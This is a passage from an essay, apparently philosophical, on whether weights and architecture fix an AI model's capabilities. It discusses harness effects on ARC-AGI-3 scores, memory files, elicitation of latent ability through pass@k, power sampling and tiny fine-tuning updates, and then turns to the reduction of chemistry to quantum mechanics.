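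The other option is to assess what the model does with a fixed prompt, harness and budget. This excludes the imaginary chess program, but it makes capability a property of the whole system, since two copies of the same weights can have different capabilities if their harnesses differ.

### Setting limits

It is possible to avoid both results by allowing a range of conditions but limiting it. Let m be the greatest length of the prompt, T the greatest number of tokens the model may write, and H the harness, including any tools. Then define

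c(m, T, H) = the highest success rate that any single prompt of at most m tokens achieves on the task, when the model writes at most T tokens in harness H.

The limit on prompt length restricts how much of the solution somebody can supply from outside. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 15.6 bits, so a 100-token prompt carries at most 195 bytes. That is enough to explain the task but far too little for a strong chess program. The 2,027 rules in the Gemini prompt need at least 12,000 tokens, since each has four tokens to match and at least two to write, and the program on the tape would add more. Requiring one prompt for the whole task also prevents anyone from supplying the answer to each question separately.

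A short prompt could still tell the model to write a chess program and then follow it. That seems harmless, because the chess knowledge would come from the weights rather than the prompt.

The limit on T rules out computations that need a million calls for one move of the head. H is harder to quantify, but Schuurmans's restriction on his surrounding program is a good model. A harness that only stores and returns text adds less than one that runs code, and one that contains a chess program adds too much.

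With a fixed sampling rule and exact arithmetic, weights and architecture determine c for every choice of m, T and H. Two copies of a model always have the same values of c, and different models usually have different ones, so the claim that weights and architecture fix capabilities is true and informative. But it is weaker than it first seemed, because they fix only how a model's success depends on its resources. To say that a model "can" do something, someone also has to choose which resources it gets and how often it must succeed.

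Nobody can try every prompt of 100 tokens. A test with one prompt and one harness gives only a lower bound on c.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another.

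The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward only the notes the model saves, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses the earlier part of the conversation instead of dropping it when the conversation gets too long. ARC Prize tested both at six settings of *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

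| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. Assuming OpenAI served the same weights throughout, changing the harness affected the score more than varying effort across its whole range did under the Provider Adapter, and about as much as it did under the Standard harness.

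The Standard scores rise from low effort upwards, with the gains shrinking at each setting after high. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe this levelling off as typical of models given more time to reason. But the score with no reasoning is twice the score at low effort. Allowing a model to write more can't lower its best achievable score, because it doesn't have to use the extra allowance. The drop from no reasoning to low effort therefore shows that at least one of these scores is well below what the model could achieve with a better prompt or harness.

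Effort settings are also only a rough measure of the budget, because ARC Prize does not report how many tokens were used at each setting. It does report that the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games both harnesses solved, so the better scores did not come from generating more tokens.

OpenAI had found the same pattern with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. The company has an interest in high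 scores and recommends its own software as the remedy, but ARC Prize's later results support its explanation.

Comparisons between models can go wrong for the same reason. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, while GPT-5.6 Sol's came from the Standard harness, under which Astra scored 62.7%.

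The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that the network produced earlier. It doesn't play the games or contribute any knowledge of them. If the allowed harnesses include the adapter, 99.9% is the better estimate of what the weights can do. ARC Prize also has a reason for using the Standard harness, since it thinks a truly general AI should be able to succeed with only the notes it chooses to keep.

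A harness called PRO-LONG gives more help by letting Astra write and run its own code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict how the guards would move. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together. However, the model came up with the ideas in the programs, and the tool ran them. In the universal-machine constructions, by contrast, a person supplies the program and the model runs it.

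### Changes around a coding agent

Claude Code is a harness in which Anthropic's models read, write and test software. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the weights, and says that developers who called the models directly were unaffected.

The first change reduced the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the models sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users could change it back, but most did not, so the company had in effect moved them to a different point on the curve. It reversed the change about a month later.

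The second was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software should have deleted the old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete all but the latest block of reasoning at every later turn. The model kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. OpenAI found much the same problem in the official ARC harness.

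The third was an instruction in the system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers under 100 words. No problem appeared in weeks of internal testing, but on one test in a later, wider set, the instruction lowered the results of two models by 3%.

Willison (2026) also concluded that the harness was to blame, not the models. InfoQ (2026) reports an independent audit of 6,852 sessions, which found that Claude had shifted from investigating a problem first towards editing files straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but it describes similar symptoms.

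The models could do as much as before with the best available settings, but less with the settings most people were using.

### Memory outside the weights

Running a language model does not change its weights. Whatever the model computes during a task exists first in the activations of a forward pass and then in the text it writes. If the software deletes that text, nothing of it remains in the model. Information needed for longer must be stored elsewhere unless the model is trained further.

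One way to do this is with *memory files*. The model or a user writes notes to a file, and the harness adds them to the prompt at the start of a later session. Claude Code uses a file called CLAUDE.md for standing instructions. After the problems in April, Anthropic added guidance to its own CLAUDE.md to make sure that changes intended for one model affect only that model. Another way is *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt.

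Suppose a company has used a coding agent for six months, and the agent has filled a file with notes on how the company's programs fit together. A second copy of the same weights starts work with an empty file. The first copy can fix in minutes a fault that takes the second all day. Giving the second copy the notes removes the difference, and deleting the first copy's notes puts it back where it began. The agent has acquired an ability, in the everyday sense, and that ability is stored in the file.

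Defenders of the claim could answer that the weights always gave the model the ability to fix the fault when it had those notes. That is true, and it is a narrow ability in the earlier sense. But if the notes are long, this answer faces the same objection as the chess program in the prompt, because a detailed enough file could contain the repair itself. Limiting the prompt's length partly addresses this objection, but it does not settle how to count notes that the model wrote without help. Their content came partly from the weights and partly from six months of reading the company's code and seeing which changes worked.

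## Latent capability: what small changes to a model reveal

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike a prompt or a file of notes, and evaluators often use it when they suspect that a model can do more than it shows. If a short round of training makes a model good at something, the model may already have had the ability. People call such a hidden ability *latent*, and they call the search for conditions or small changes that bring it out *elicitation*.

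Harding and Sharadin accept two principles that are in tension. The first is that fine-tuning produces a different model. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and training a new model that starts from the old one's weights. The second is that if a model needs very little fine-tuning to succeed at a task, compared with its original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model could already do the task.

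The two principles are compatible, since one is about which model succeeded and the other is about evidence, but the second needs some defence. Changing one weight from −2 to −1 turns the exclusive-or network into one that computes "or", and nobody would conclude that the original could compute "or" all along. On the orthodox analysis, a model has a capability only if its original weights already succeed under some background conditions. Success after a little fine-tuning is at best a sign that such conditions exist, and somebody still has to find them.

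### Many attempts at the same problem

One easy change to the background conditions is to let the model try more than once. *Pass@k* counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would normally count as unable to solve it, but its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

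Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model new ways of solving problems or only makes it use the ones it already had more often, and they have used pass@k in this dispute. Reinforcement learning starts here from a *base model*, which has been through only the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. To make the model better at mathematics or programming, developers let it write several answers to each of many problems, check the answers with a program, and adjust the weights to make successful answers more probable. This greatly increases the share of problems the model solves at the first attempt.

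Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. The table gives the average pass@k over the two problems.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. In mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both the same prompts without worked examples. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every test. On one test, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar for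 programming and picture-based problems, although the starting models there had already had some fine-tuning. In one training run, the success rate at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

Some of these successes could be luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding an unclear case. These numbers are small, but luck is a poor explanation for the programming results, because a guessed program is very unlikely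 to pass all its tests.

They also tested a model that had trained on long solutions written by a stronger model, a method called *distillation*. It scored higher than its base model however many attempts both had, so large values of k, the number of attempts, don't automatically favour base models.

The results show that the base models could produce sound solutions to most of the problems the trained models solved, but not that training added no ability. A pass@100 of 87% is useful only if somebody can recognise the right answer among a hundred, so pass@k describes a model together with a perfect checker. If an ability requires reliable success without a checker, training did add something. With enough attempts, even UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks tokens at random, would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict themselves to practical numbers of attempts.

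Others reply that the training was too short. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that a training curriculum can too. Yue and colleagues leave the question open. When they increased the number of answers per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it.

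Pass@k alone may never show whether training gave a model a new capability. One sound solution proves that the base model can solve a problem, but repeated failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt would still fail all of 1,024 attempts about 5% of the time. If a trained model solves a problem that its base model never solved, it may have learned something new, or training may have raised its chance of success from one in ten thousand to one in two.

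### A different way of choosing tokens

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only the sampling rule of three models, without using a checker or altering the weights. The new rule favours answers that have a high overall probability under the model.

Lowering the temperature doesn't do this, because it favours probable tokens one at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B. Only one complete answer begins with A, and it has probability 0.40. Three begin with B, and each has probability 0.20.

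| Sampling rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of starting with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.60² = 0.36 | 31% |
| Power sampling, exponent 2 | 0.40² = 0.16 | 3 × 0.20² = 0.12 | 57% |

The most probable complete answer begins with A, but the lower temperature makes A less likely. *Power sampling* makes A more likely because it raises the probability of each complete answer to a power before adding up the results for answers that begin the same way.

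Nobody can list every possible answer to a maths problem, so Karan and Du approximate the rule. Their software picks a random point in a draft and has the model rewrite everything after it. The software then randomly keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that depend on how probable the model rates each, and repeats. In their experiments this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were as follows.

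| Method | 500 maths problems | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The first three rows use the same weights. On the maths problems, reinforcement learning gained 28.9 points, and power sampling gained 25.2 without training. Lowering the temperature alone gained 19.4, about two thirds as much as reinforcement learning.

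The largest difference in the paper came from another model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, with which power sampling beat reinforcement learning by 59.8 points on programming. That difference is less impressive than it looks because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

Power sampling contains no mathematical knowledge and is given no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from the weights. On the orthodox analysis, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve about three quarters of these problems. This does not justify a conclusion about all reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement-learning models in the comparison were trained on only one set of maths problems.

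 Work on such rules continued in 2026, for example in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which uses the model's uncertainty to guide power sampling.

Some developers now routinely count rare successes when they evaluate a base model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the length and quality of the worked examples in a prompt can change a base model's score substantially. On hard problems, such examples can also limit how long the model reasons, so the paper leaves them out and uses pass@k with many attempts. It adds that two other recent base models can solve difficult tasks this way, though few of their attempts succeed.

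### Training thirteen numbers

Researchers have also looked for the smallest change to the weights that works. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, but let the training adjust only 13 numbers. Their method replaces each matrix of weights W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

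U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it has the strongest effect. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and stay fixed during training. Only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on change, and many weight matrices can share them. The 13 numbers therefore alter a huge number of weights, but only in combinations that the original weights and the random matrices allow.

The model solved 91% of the GSM8K problems with 13 trained numbers and 95% with 120. Training it to imitate written solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update then has to encode irrelevant details of the solutions, such as their wording, along with the useful part. In reinforcement learning, each attempt provides at most one useful bit, which is whether the answer was right.

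It is unclear how much training the 13 numbers improved the model on GSM8K. The text gives its score before training as 76%, but the table of results gives 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one. If the table is right, the gain was about 3 points, not 15. The evidence from harder problems is better. In a separate experiment, training 13 numbers raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights, which raised it to 55.2%. However, the scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier paper, so differences in testing could explain part of the improvement.

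Donoway and others had found something similar across a wider range of tasks and models. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), they trained 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

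### What 208 bits can and cannot contain

Each of the 13 numbers takes up 16 bits, so the whole update has 208 bits and can take at most 2²⁰⁸ values, or about 4 × 10⁶². Once the old weights, the architecture and the random matrices are in place, they determine a list of at most 2²⁰⁸ possible models, and training picks one of them. (The researchers also picked the best of seven learning rates, which adds less than three bits.)

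A prompt of about 13 tokens can carry 208 bits. At the same precision, the model's weights take up about 122 billion bits. To solve a word problem, a model has to understand English, know facts such as how many eggs are in a dozen, and be able to multiply. The update is far too small to hold all that, and the random matrices contain none of it. So nearly everything the new model does with a word problem must come from the old weights and architecture.

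Selecting the right model from 4 × 10⁶² could arguably be part of the ability, since selection alone can produce a high score on the questions used to select. Suppose each model answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The best one would get about 760 right, but it would get only about half of any new questions right, because the selection had stored information only about those particular answers. Morris and colleagues tested their models on problems that were not in the training set. Selection can help there only if the list includes models that are good at word problems in general, and the old weights determine whether it does.

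The same method gives different results with different original weights. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems. If so, the update might partly bring out memorized solutions, which would still come from the original weights but would be a less interesting ability. The researchers also note that their results cover only mathematics, and suggest that the update may mainly change the model's style, for instance by making its answers longer.

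A second version of the objection is harder to answer. Suppose a long program fails because of one wrong character. Correcting it takes only a few bits, and almost everything the corrected program does comes from the old text, but the old program still didn't work. By the same reasoning, the small update shows that the new model's ability came mostly from the old weights, but not that the old model already had it.

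This seems right, and it limits what fine-tuning can prove. Showing that the old model had the ability requires evidence from the old weights under some permitted conditions. Power sampling provides that evidence for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without it, a small update shows only that the old model was close to having the ability.

### Facts the model has never seen

The bit count is a much stricter limit for arbitrary facts. Storing random seven-digit telephone numbers for 10,000 people takes about 23 bits per number, or about 232,000 bits in total. A 208-bit update has room for eight of the numbers.

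An update of that size could not teach a model the directory, so if a model recited it correctly afterward, nearly all the numbers must already have been in its weights. In this case, success after a small update would be very strong evidence of what the old model contained, even if no prompt had ever brought it out.

The exclusive-or network is at the other extreme. There are 18 ways to raise or lower one of its nine weights by 1, so specifying one takes about 4.2 bits. The complete table of outputs for "or" takes only four bits. The change carries enough information to specify the whole ability, so its small size is not evidence that the network already had that ability.

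### Elicitation cost

These cases suggest treating latent capability as a matter of degree. One possible measure is the smallest number of bits that somebody has to supply from outside, by a fixed method, before a model succeeds reliably at a task. The smaller this number is relative to the number of bits needed to specify the ability from scratch, the more latent the ability is.

The same scale applies to repeated attempts, because picking out a success also takes information. If one attempt in 50 succeeds, picking out a successful one takes about log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits.

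| Case | Bits from outside | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| UNIFORM giving a particular ten-token answer | About 156 for each answer | The answer itself takes about 156 |
| Base model with a 2% success rate | About 5.6 for each problem | A full solution takes far more |
| Qwen with 13 trained numbers | 208 for all problems together | The old weights take up 122 billion |
| Model learning the telephone directory | About 232,000 | The directory itself takes about 232,000 |

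The person who picks out UNIFORM's answer supplies all the information in it, whereas the base model supplies most of its own solution. Over many problems, the 13 numbers add even less information than a checker does, because the same numbers work for every problem, while the checker has to supply a few bits for each one. For 500 problems with a 2% success rate, the checker's bits would total about 2,800.

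Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a way to measure something close to this during training. They imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Alice sends Bob the correct answers to a series of questions in a code based on the model's predictions. An answer the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so expected answers take fewer bits than surprising ones. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. The *excess description length* is the total number of bits Alice sends, minus the bits she would need to send the same number of new answers using the final model.

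Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, at 1 bit per answer, and end at 0.1 bits per answer after 100 examples. The first model reaches its final level after two examples, so its excess is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 bits. The second stays at 1 bit for 60 examples and then drops to its final level, so its excess is 60 × 0.9 = 54 bits. Both have the same scores before and after training, but the first needed much less information to improve, which suggests that it already had most of the ability.

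*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models. Across several model families and tasks, bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether a model had relevant knowledge beforehand. These results support Harding and Sharadin's second principle better than the small size of an update does alone, because the experimenters had independent evidence of what the models knew.

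However, excess description length is a poor measure of how much of the telephone directory a model has memorised. Learning the first 9,000 numbers doesn't help a model predict the rest, so the measure would be close to zero even if the model had memorised all of them. Donoway and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure only learning that applies to new cases. For arbitrary facts, one has to count the stored bits directly.

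The size of the update needed to elicit a capability also depends on the training method. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, imitating written solutions took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. An untried method might need fewer than 13 numbers, so every measured size is only an upper limit on the smallest update that would work. The method must also contain no information about the task, or someone could hide a chess program in the supposedly random matrices and switch it on with one bit.

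Once the method, the task and the required success rate are fixed, a model's weights and architecture determine how much it takes to elicit a capability. Two copies of a model would respond identically to every possible update, so the amount is the same for both even if nobody ever fine-tunes either. As Harding and Sharadin say, the fine-tuned model is a different model, but how little it takes to produce it is a fact about the original.

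A change that takes few bits to describe can still be hard to find. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring the difficulty of elicitation by the computation that fine-tuning takes, which can be large even when the number of bits is small. Morris and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 GSM8K problems three times, with four attempts at each problem each time, so it took 90,000 attempts to find 26 bytes. Anyone with the same model and the same random matrices could then copy those 26 bytes and get the same result without training.

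## Reduction: how far quantum mechanics accounts for chemistry

Supervenience does not guarantee reduction, and chemistry is a good case for studying the difference. For a century, people have tried to derive chemistry from quantum mechanics. They have had much success, but philosophers still argue about a few failures.

### Reducing theories and reducing things

The best-known account of reduction comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry* explains its two requirements. *Connectability* requires *bridge laws* that link any terms found only in the higher-level theory to terms of the lower-level one. *Derivability* requires that the higher-level theory's laws follow from the lower-level theory's laws and the bridge laws.

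The basic equations of quantum mechanics contain masses, charges and distances, but no bonds. A bridging definition could connect the equations to chemistry by equating the length of a bond with the distance between two nuclei at which the molecule has the least energy. Someone who calculates the energy at every distance and finds the minimum has then derived a chemical fact from physics.

Nagel thought in 1961 that the reduction of chemistry was making "slow if steady headway", as the philosopher Robin Hendry reports in his survey article *Chemistry* (2008). Eric Scerri, another philosopher of chemistry, later set a stricter standard, which forbids the calculations from using any experimental results. Others reply that Nagel never required this.

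Nagel's account is about theories. *Ontological* reduction is the separate claim that molecules are nothing more than the electrons and nuclei they consist of, regardless of what anyone can derive. Philosophers disagree about what it requires. One definition requires only that physical properties determine chemical ones, which is little more than supervenience. Hendry also requires that all of a chemical property's causal powers come from those of the underlying physical properties. By his definition, a molecule's shape could supervene on physical facts without reducing to them.

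### Dirac's remark and the molecular Hamiltonian

Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were already known, but that applying them exactly leads to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". He therefore wanted physicists to develop approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atoms and molecules without too much computation. On this view, the known laws fix chemistry even where people cannot work out the results exactly.

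The central equation is Schrödinger's, which for a molecule in a steady state is

Hψ = Eψ.

Here ψ is the *wavefunction*, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the particles. The square of that number's size gives the probability of finding the particles in that arrangement. E is the total energy, and H is the *Hamiltonian*, the expression for the energy of the system. In units that make the electron's mass and charge equal to 1, it is

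H = −Σ ∇²_A/2M_A − Σ ∇²_i/2 + Σ Z_A Z_B/R_AB + Σ 1/r_ij − Σ Z_A/r_Ai.

A and B label nuclei, and i and j label electrons. M is the mass of a nucleus, Z is its charge, and R and r are distances between particles. ∇² measures how sharply the wavefunction curves as one particle moves, and sharper curving means more kinetic energy. The last column of the table gives the number of terms for C₈H₈, a molecule with 16 nuclei and 56 electrons.

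| Part of H | What it stands for | Terms for C₈H₈ |
|---|---|---|
| −Σ ∇²_A/2M_A | Kinetic energy of the nuclei | 16 |
| −Σ ∇²_i/2 | Kinetic energy of the electrons | 56 |
| Σ Z_A Z_B/R_AB | Repulsion between pairs of nuclei | 120 |
| Σ 1/r_ij | Repulsion between pairs of electrons | 1,540 |
| −Σ Z_A/r_Ai | Attraction between nuclei and electrons | 896 |

A molecule's Hamiltonian includes only electrical forces, because gravity and the nuclear forces make no noticeable difference at this scale. Anyone who knows which particles a molecule contains can write down the Hamiltonian without knowing anything about the molecule's bonds or shape.

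Solving the equation is much harder. The solution can be written as an exact formula for the hydrogen atom, which has one electron, but not for helium, which has two. The main obstacle is that electrons repel each other, so the behaviour of each one depends on where all the others are.

### Holding the nuclei still

Chemists nearly always use the *Born–Oppenheimer approximation* for molecules. Even the lightest nucleus, a single proton, has 1,836 times the mass of an electron, so with the same momentum it moves 1,836 times more slowly. In *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry*, Hendry divides the approximation into two steps. Chemists first write the wavefunction as a product of a nuclear part and an electronic part, then treat the nuclei as if they were at rest.

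The kinetic energy of the nuclei then drops out and their repulsion becomes a constant, which leaves an equation for the electrons alone. Chemists solve it for one arrangement of the nuclei, move the nuclei slightly and solve it again. The results form a *potential energy surface*, a landscape whose height is the energy and whose valleys are the stable shapes.

In *Philosophy of Chemistry*, Scerri works through the simplest case, a hydrogen molecule that has lost one of its two electrons. The calculated energy is −0.602342 hartrees (the natural unit of energy for atoms), and the measured energy is −0.596689, a difference of about 1%. Most of this difference is the nuclei's vibrational energy, which chemists usually add in a later step.

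The theoretical chemists R. Guy Woolley and Brian Sutcliffe have objected since the 1970s that the method assumes the molecular shape it should explain, because the chemist chooses where to put the nuclei. Woolley wrote in 1978 that nobody can calculate a molecule's structure from only its electrons, its nuclei and the forces between them. Hans Primas reached a related conclusion, which Hendry summarises as the view that molecular structure is something chemists read into a fundamentally quantum-mechanical world.

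Some philosophers add that a nucleus at rest in an exact place violates Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which no particle has both an exact position and an exact momentum. This objection appears in the debate over *Why molecular structure cannot be strictly reduced to quantum mechanics* (Martínez González, Fortin and Lombardi, 2019). Scerri replies that the calculation covers many positions of the nuclei, which in effect restores their motion. He also points out that some quantum chemists specialise in calculations without the Born–Oppenheimer approximation.

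Scerri's reply works well for two nuclei. Only one distance varies, so chemists can find the lowest point on the curve without knowing the bond length in advance. But the shape of a molecule with 16 nuclei depends on 42 independent distances and angles. Trying ten values of each would take 10⁴² calculations. Chemists therefore usually start from a structure known from experiments, calculate the energy of similar arrangements, and confirm that the known structure is near a local energy minimum.

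Quantum chemistry thus relies on experiments in practice. But in principle, the complete surface for C₈H₈ would have a valley for every stable arrangement of the atoms, including ones nobody had thought of. The surface would not show which valley a given molecule is in.

### Two substances with one Hamiltonian

By the early 19th century, chemists knew of different substances made of the same elements in the same proportions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they introduced structural formulas to tell these *isomers* apart. Franklin and Seifert discuss two isomers with the formula C₈H₈ in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*. In cubane, the carbon atoms sit at the corners of a cube, each with a hydrogen atom attached. In styrene, six carbon atoms form a ring and the other two form a chain attached to it.

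Cubane and styrene contain the same 16 nuclei and 56 electrons, so all 2,628 terms in their Hamiltonians are the same. The Hamiltonian alone therefore cannot determine whether a molecule is cubane or styrene. Their Born–Oppenheimer equations differ only because the chemist has put in different positions for the nuclei.

Chemical structure could still supervene on physical facts, because a Hamiltonian is only part of a molecule's physical description. The molecule also has a quantum state, which differs between cubane and styrene. Similarly, two solar systems could have identical suns and planets and obey the same law of gravity but have their planets in different orbits, and those orbits would still supervene on physical facts.

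The equation for how a quantum state Ψ changes over time makes the same point:

iħ ∂Ψ/∂t = HΨ,

where ħ is a constant of nature and i is the square root of −1. If two molecules have the same H but start with different Ψ, they will still have different Ψ later. A counterexample to supervenience would need two molecules with the same Hamiltonian, quantum state and surroundings but different structures. The isomers are not such a pair.

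A related problem about symmetry is harder. Electrical forces have no preferred direction and do not distinguish left from right. Many molecules, however, come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. If L and R are the states of the left-handed and right-handed forms, the state of lowest energy is

(L + R)/√2,

which is a *superposition*, a combination of both. Yet chemists always find one form or the other. The physicist Friedrich Hund drew attention to this puzzle in 1927.

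The two forms also rotate polarised light in opposite directions, by angles that can be measured. Hendry notes that calculations with fixed nuclei can reproduce these angles, whereas exact solutions for an isolated molecule should give an angle of zero. Fixing the nuclei barely changes the calculated energy but completely changes the symmetry, so Woolley denies that it is an approximation to the exact theory.

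Hund's own explanation was that a molecule can stay in one form for a very long time. L is a possible state, but it changes over time. If the two lowest energy levels differ by Δ, a molecule that starts as L turns into R after a time of h/2Δ, where h is Planck's constant. Ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that can turn inside out, does so in about 20 trillionths of a second. For a sugar molecule, Δ is so small that nobody has seen the change. A symmetrical Hamiltonian therefore allows molecules that are not symmetrical. Hund's explanation leaves open how a molecule comes to be in state L or R rather than in a combination of the two.

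### Hendry's case for strong emergence

Hendry thinks the problems of isomers and symmetry may have a more radical explanation, which is that molecular structure is *strongly emergent*. By this he means that physics cannot predict or explain it even in principle. This would not require breaking any physical law. The laws might leave several possibilities open, and the molecule's structure would determine which of them happens. The structure would then partly determine how the molecule's own electrons and nuclei move, which philosophers call *downward causation*.

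Hendry compares quantum mechanics with thermodynamics, the general theory of heat and energy. The laws of thermodynamics apply to everything, but nobody can use them without further information about the system. Similarly, the Schrödinger equation covers every possible arrangement of the particles in C₈H₈, and chemists supply the structure. Hendry concludes that the scientific evidence supports strong emergence at least as well as it supports reduction, but he commits to neither.

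This argument opposes reduction but not supervenience. In his 2008 article, Hendry accepts that kinds of chemical substance supervene on microphysical properties if, as he believes, their microscopic structure defines them. In *Reframing the Reduction-Emergence Debate around Chemistry*, Vanessa Seifert also attributes supervenience to his theory of strong emergence. Supervenience is compatible with strong emergence if each molecular structure has its own law of nature. Two molecules that matched in every physical detail would fall under the same law and have the same structure, but nobody could derive that structure from the general laws of quantum mechanics.

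Isomers provide little support for strong emergence. Hendry takes Newton's mechanics as his model of a complete theory, and it fixes the future positions of the planets given their current positions and motions. Quantum mechanics should be allowed a starting state too, and with the right one it distinguishes cubane from styrene. The symmetry problem supports Hendry better, because it raises the question of whether any physical process leads to states with a definite shape.

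### The measurement problem

Franklin and Seifert reply that this question isn't special to chemistry. They argue that it is a case of the *measurement problem*, which concerns quantum mechanics as a whole. Following the philosopher Tim Maudlin, they present it as a conflict between three statements that all seem true:

- The wavefunction describes all the physical properties of a system.
- The wavefunction always changes according to a linear equation, such as Schrödinger's.
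- Measurements have definite outcomes.

"Linear" means that the equation acts on each part of a combination separately. Suppose a left-handed molecule makes an instrument show "left" and a right-handed one makes it show "right". A molecule in the state (L + R)/√2 must then put the instrument into a combination of showing "left" and showing "right", but real instruments show one or the other.

Each of the main solutions gives up one of the statements. On the *many-worlds* interpretation, both outcomes occur, in separate branches of reality, and an observer in either branch sees only one. In the *de Broglie–Bohm* theory, particles have definite positions that the wavefunction does not include. *Spontaneous collapse* theories replace the linear equation with one that sometimes turns a combination into a single outcome. Franklin and Seifert argue that all three also explain why chemists observe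 definite structures, so structure need not act on a molecule from above.

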